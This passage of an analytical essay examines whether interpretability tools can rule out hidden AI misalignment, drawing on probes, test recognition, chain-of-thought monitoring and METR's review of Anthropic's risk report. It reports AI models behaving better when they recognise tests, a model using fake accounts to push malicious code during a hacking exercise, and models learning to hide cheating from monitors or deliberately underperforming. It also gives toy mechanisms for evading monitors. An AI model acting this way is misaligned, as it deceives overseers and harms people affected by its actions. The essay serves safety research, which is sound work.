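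The wider search is good evidence that few such incidents remain in those records. But finding all four known cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that catches only 47% of such incidents. Anthropic could at least search for web addresses, but nobody knows what an undiscovered harmful mechanism would look like in a list of activations.

Another approach would be to explain everything the network computes, so that no dangerous computation is missed. Current tools leave some of the computation unexplained, and that can include the most important part. For example, error nodes, which represent the unexplained computation, kept researchers from tracing Haiku's refusal back to a garbled request.

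### When models outgrow the tools

A probe or an SAE fitted to one model's activations on ordinary text may not work on the long, unfamiliar tasks newer models carry out. Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. Henry points out that this describes the Hugging Face incident well.

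More capable models also take more work to interpret. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. Those components explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly.

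New behaviour is a separate difficulty from new inputs. Researchers can't fit a probe to real examples of a kind of sabotage that no model has attempted, so they have to invent examples and hope that real ones will look similar inside the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The report's safety case for current models rests partly on experience with earlier ones, so a sudden change would weaken it.

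Scale can also make known concepts easier to find. Aamir and Bin Adil found a usable capitulation direction only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and larger models may represent some concepts more cleanly. But finding known concepts more easily does not rule out unknown ones that matter.

### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment if the model can tell the two apart, as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case showed. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so reading its reasoning may not reveal that it recognised the test.

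Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to read this recognition from the activations. Their method uses two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description must contain information about the activation. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

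That training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. Like a probe, a description can also reveal information that the model holds but does not use. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. They also tested the descriptions on deliberately misaligned models. AI agents that could read the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong than agents using the baseline methods.

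Developers need to know whether test recognition affects behaviour, as a dispute from October 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test.

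If recognising the test improved the newer models' behaviour, suppressing that recognition should make their behaviour worse, whereas if training improved it, their behaviour should stay about the same. As in the Sonnet 4.5 case, though, worse behaviour could also be a side effect of the intervention.

Henry argues that a model that acts differently when watched defeats testing, but doesn't obviously defeat reading what the model computes. This is right about the recognition itself, which leaves traces during the test. A harmful plan may leave none. Here is an invented model in which "opportunity" is 1 when the model could do harm and "test" is 1 when it recognises a test:

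harm = ReLU(opportunity − 2 × test)

In a test with an opportunity, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2 = −1, so harm is zero. In deployment, harm is 1. Harm is zero in every recording from the tests, and any method based on slopes also gives zero, because small changes to either value leave the output at zero. Halving the recognition signal raises the sum to 0, so harm is still zero. Harm appears only when a researcher reduces the signal by more than half.

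An experiment that finds no hidden misbehaviour may therefore have suppressed the recognition too weakly. Suppressing it more strongly risks producing activations unlike any the model produces by itself.

It's also unclear whether recognizing a test makes a model more or less careful. It may make a model more careful in an ethical dilemma and less careful in a hacking exercise. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. A developer who reads "this is a test" from the activations still has to run experiments to learn how it affects the model's behavior.

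### Reasoning that never reaches the page

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of today's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

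Newer models rely less on writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, citing the model's system card (the safety document released with it). OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR raised a related concern in its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, saying that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

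As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, evidence from their internals becomes more valuable but also harder to check. For example, researchers might train a deception probe on cases where the model wrote down its intention to deceive. If the model's activations are different when it deceives without writing down its intention, the probe may miss the deception, and researchers won't be able to detect the mistake from the transcript.

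These concerns helped change the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey announced the change in December 2026, writing that the team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of bad behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

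The new priorities mean that one of the groups most committed to complete explanations is not counting on having them soon. This doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons concern urgent needs, and a team can postpone a goal it still considers reachable.

### When training uses the monitor

If a monitor can detect bad behaviour, it is tempting to penalise whatever sets it off during training. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, cites OpenAI's finding that penalising bad thoughts in a chain of thought teaches models to hide them. The same could happen to activations. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both 1 when a model is about to cheat and 0 otherwise. A probe reads the first number, and later layers use only the second:

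| | First number (probe reads it) | Second number (later layers use it) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | Cheats, alarm sounds |
| Training removes the cheating | 0 | 0 | Honest, no alarm |
| Training removes the signal | 0 | 1 | Cheats, no alarm |

Both changes avoid the penalty. If cheating also earns a higher task score, training will favour the change that removes the signal and leaves the cheating.

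Causal knowledge would help here. If the researchers had used interventions to choose which number to monitor, the model could not have silenced the alarm so easily, because setting the second number to 0 would also stop the cheating. With enough training, though, the model might learn to cheat by another route. A safer policy is to keep the monitor out of training, but developers may not always manage this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, devotes a section to how much Anthropic's training exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading.

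Using a monitor to choose between finished models causes a milder problem. Suppose 10% of candidate models are misaligned, and the monitor catches 80% of those without any false alarms. About 2% of the models that pass will be misaligned. Their clean results provide no further evidence about the models that passed, so a developer who cites those results again at release is counting the same evidence twice.

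Behavioural tests face similar pressure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

### Can interpretability secure alignment?

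The most prominent case for optimism is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He hopes for something like an MRI scan of a model that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and a tendency to seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

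Such exercises are valuable because their answers are known, which makes it possible to estimate s. But a reliable scan may come too late. Amodei expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he put a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035. He proposes export controls on chips partly to gain a year or two for interpretability, which would close only part of that gap. Detecting most problems would also be a great achievement, but it would not rule out the rest.

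Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever explain large models in terms of neurons and circuits. They argue that a model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that models often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that researchers can learn little from single parts. They think researchers should study patterns across many neurons, just as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. In representation engineering, the approach they prefer, researchers find such patterns for concepts like honesty and strengthen or weaken them.

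Some later evidence supports them, since the simple direction that exposed Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour did not depend on SAEs or circuits. But the same result makes it hard to maintain their May 2025 claim that the returns from interpretability as a whole have been "roughly nonexistent". Their argument about unusual cases also counts against their own methods, because a single direction for honesty compresses a model even more than a circuit does. A short explanation can still be enough for a narrow question, such as whether test recognition changed one result, because answering it doesn't require summarising the whole model.

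Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes a position between these two. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. He still thinks it can be useful, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* he lists the Sonnet 4.5 test among the cases that influenced him.

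How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. If three monitors each miss 10% of cases independently, only 0.1% of cases get past all three. If each still misses 10% overall, but in 5% of cases the model does something that defeats all three, just over 5% get through, about 50 times as many, even if their other misses are independent. Test recognition could cause such a shared failure, since it can affect behaviour, written reasoning and activations in the same test. Internal monitoring is therefore most useful if it catches cases that the other layers miss, even if it catches fewer in total.

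In a survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that standard safety training and testing are not robust to deception by a model that only appears aligned, but that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for such failures. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations as a separate risk. According to the University of Oxford, the survey's criteria for a good explanation are that it is accurate, complete, consistent, testable and easy to understand. Completeness matters most for ruling out a danger, because an explanation could meet the other four criteria and still leave out the mechanism that causes a disaster.

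Experiments on a model's internals can also add to false confidence, as the perfect scores on untrained models showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In its August report, Anthropic had the hardest of the four jobs, because it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. To support this, it claimed, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claimed that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts.

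Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to produce misalignment through training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It rates the danger as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone and "very unlikely" overall. As with the layers of monitoring, combining the lines supports the lower overall rating only if they are not all wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could make the results for both earlier and current models misleading.

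In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

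The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve. METR had relied on it in 2025 as well. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for risks from automated AI research. That review covers a different danger, and METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for it.

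### Would more causal knowledge have changed the judgement?

It could most easily have changed METR's view of the models' capabilities. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, it may be more capable than its scores suggest, which would weaken METR's main reason for reassurance. Researchers could test for this by suppressing the activations that seem to accompany deliberate failure and checking whether the model's scores rise. A large rise would be alarming, but no rise would be only mildly reassuring, because the researchers might have changed the wrong activations or changed them too little.

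Causal experiments can similarly reveal unnoticed misalignment more easily than they can rule it out. One successful intervention can reveal that a model misbehaves when it stops recognising a test, as happened with Sonnet 4.5, but explaining a hundred harmless behaviours would not show that the next one is harmless. More causal experiments of the current kind could therefore have shown that the risk was higher than METR thought, but they would probably not have persuaded METR that the report had ruled out misalignment.

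Causal knowledge of the model would not have addressed some of METR's concerns. Weak monitoring leaves behaviour unobserved even if researchers understand every mechanism they have studied. A full map of what affects what would not be enough either. Henry notes that scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

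A measured detection rate might have made a difference. Outsiders could plant different kinds of misalignment in copies of a model, train some of the copies to hide it, and ask Anthropic to find the problems without telling it which copies have them. If Anthropic found all of 30 planted problems and raised few false alarms, METR could be 95% confident that the methods catch at least 90% of problems like those. The figure would not cover problems that arise in ordinary training and look different inside the model.
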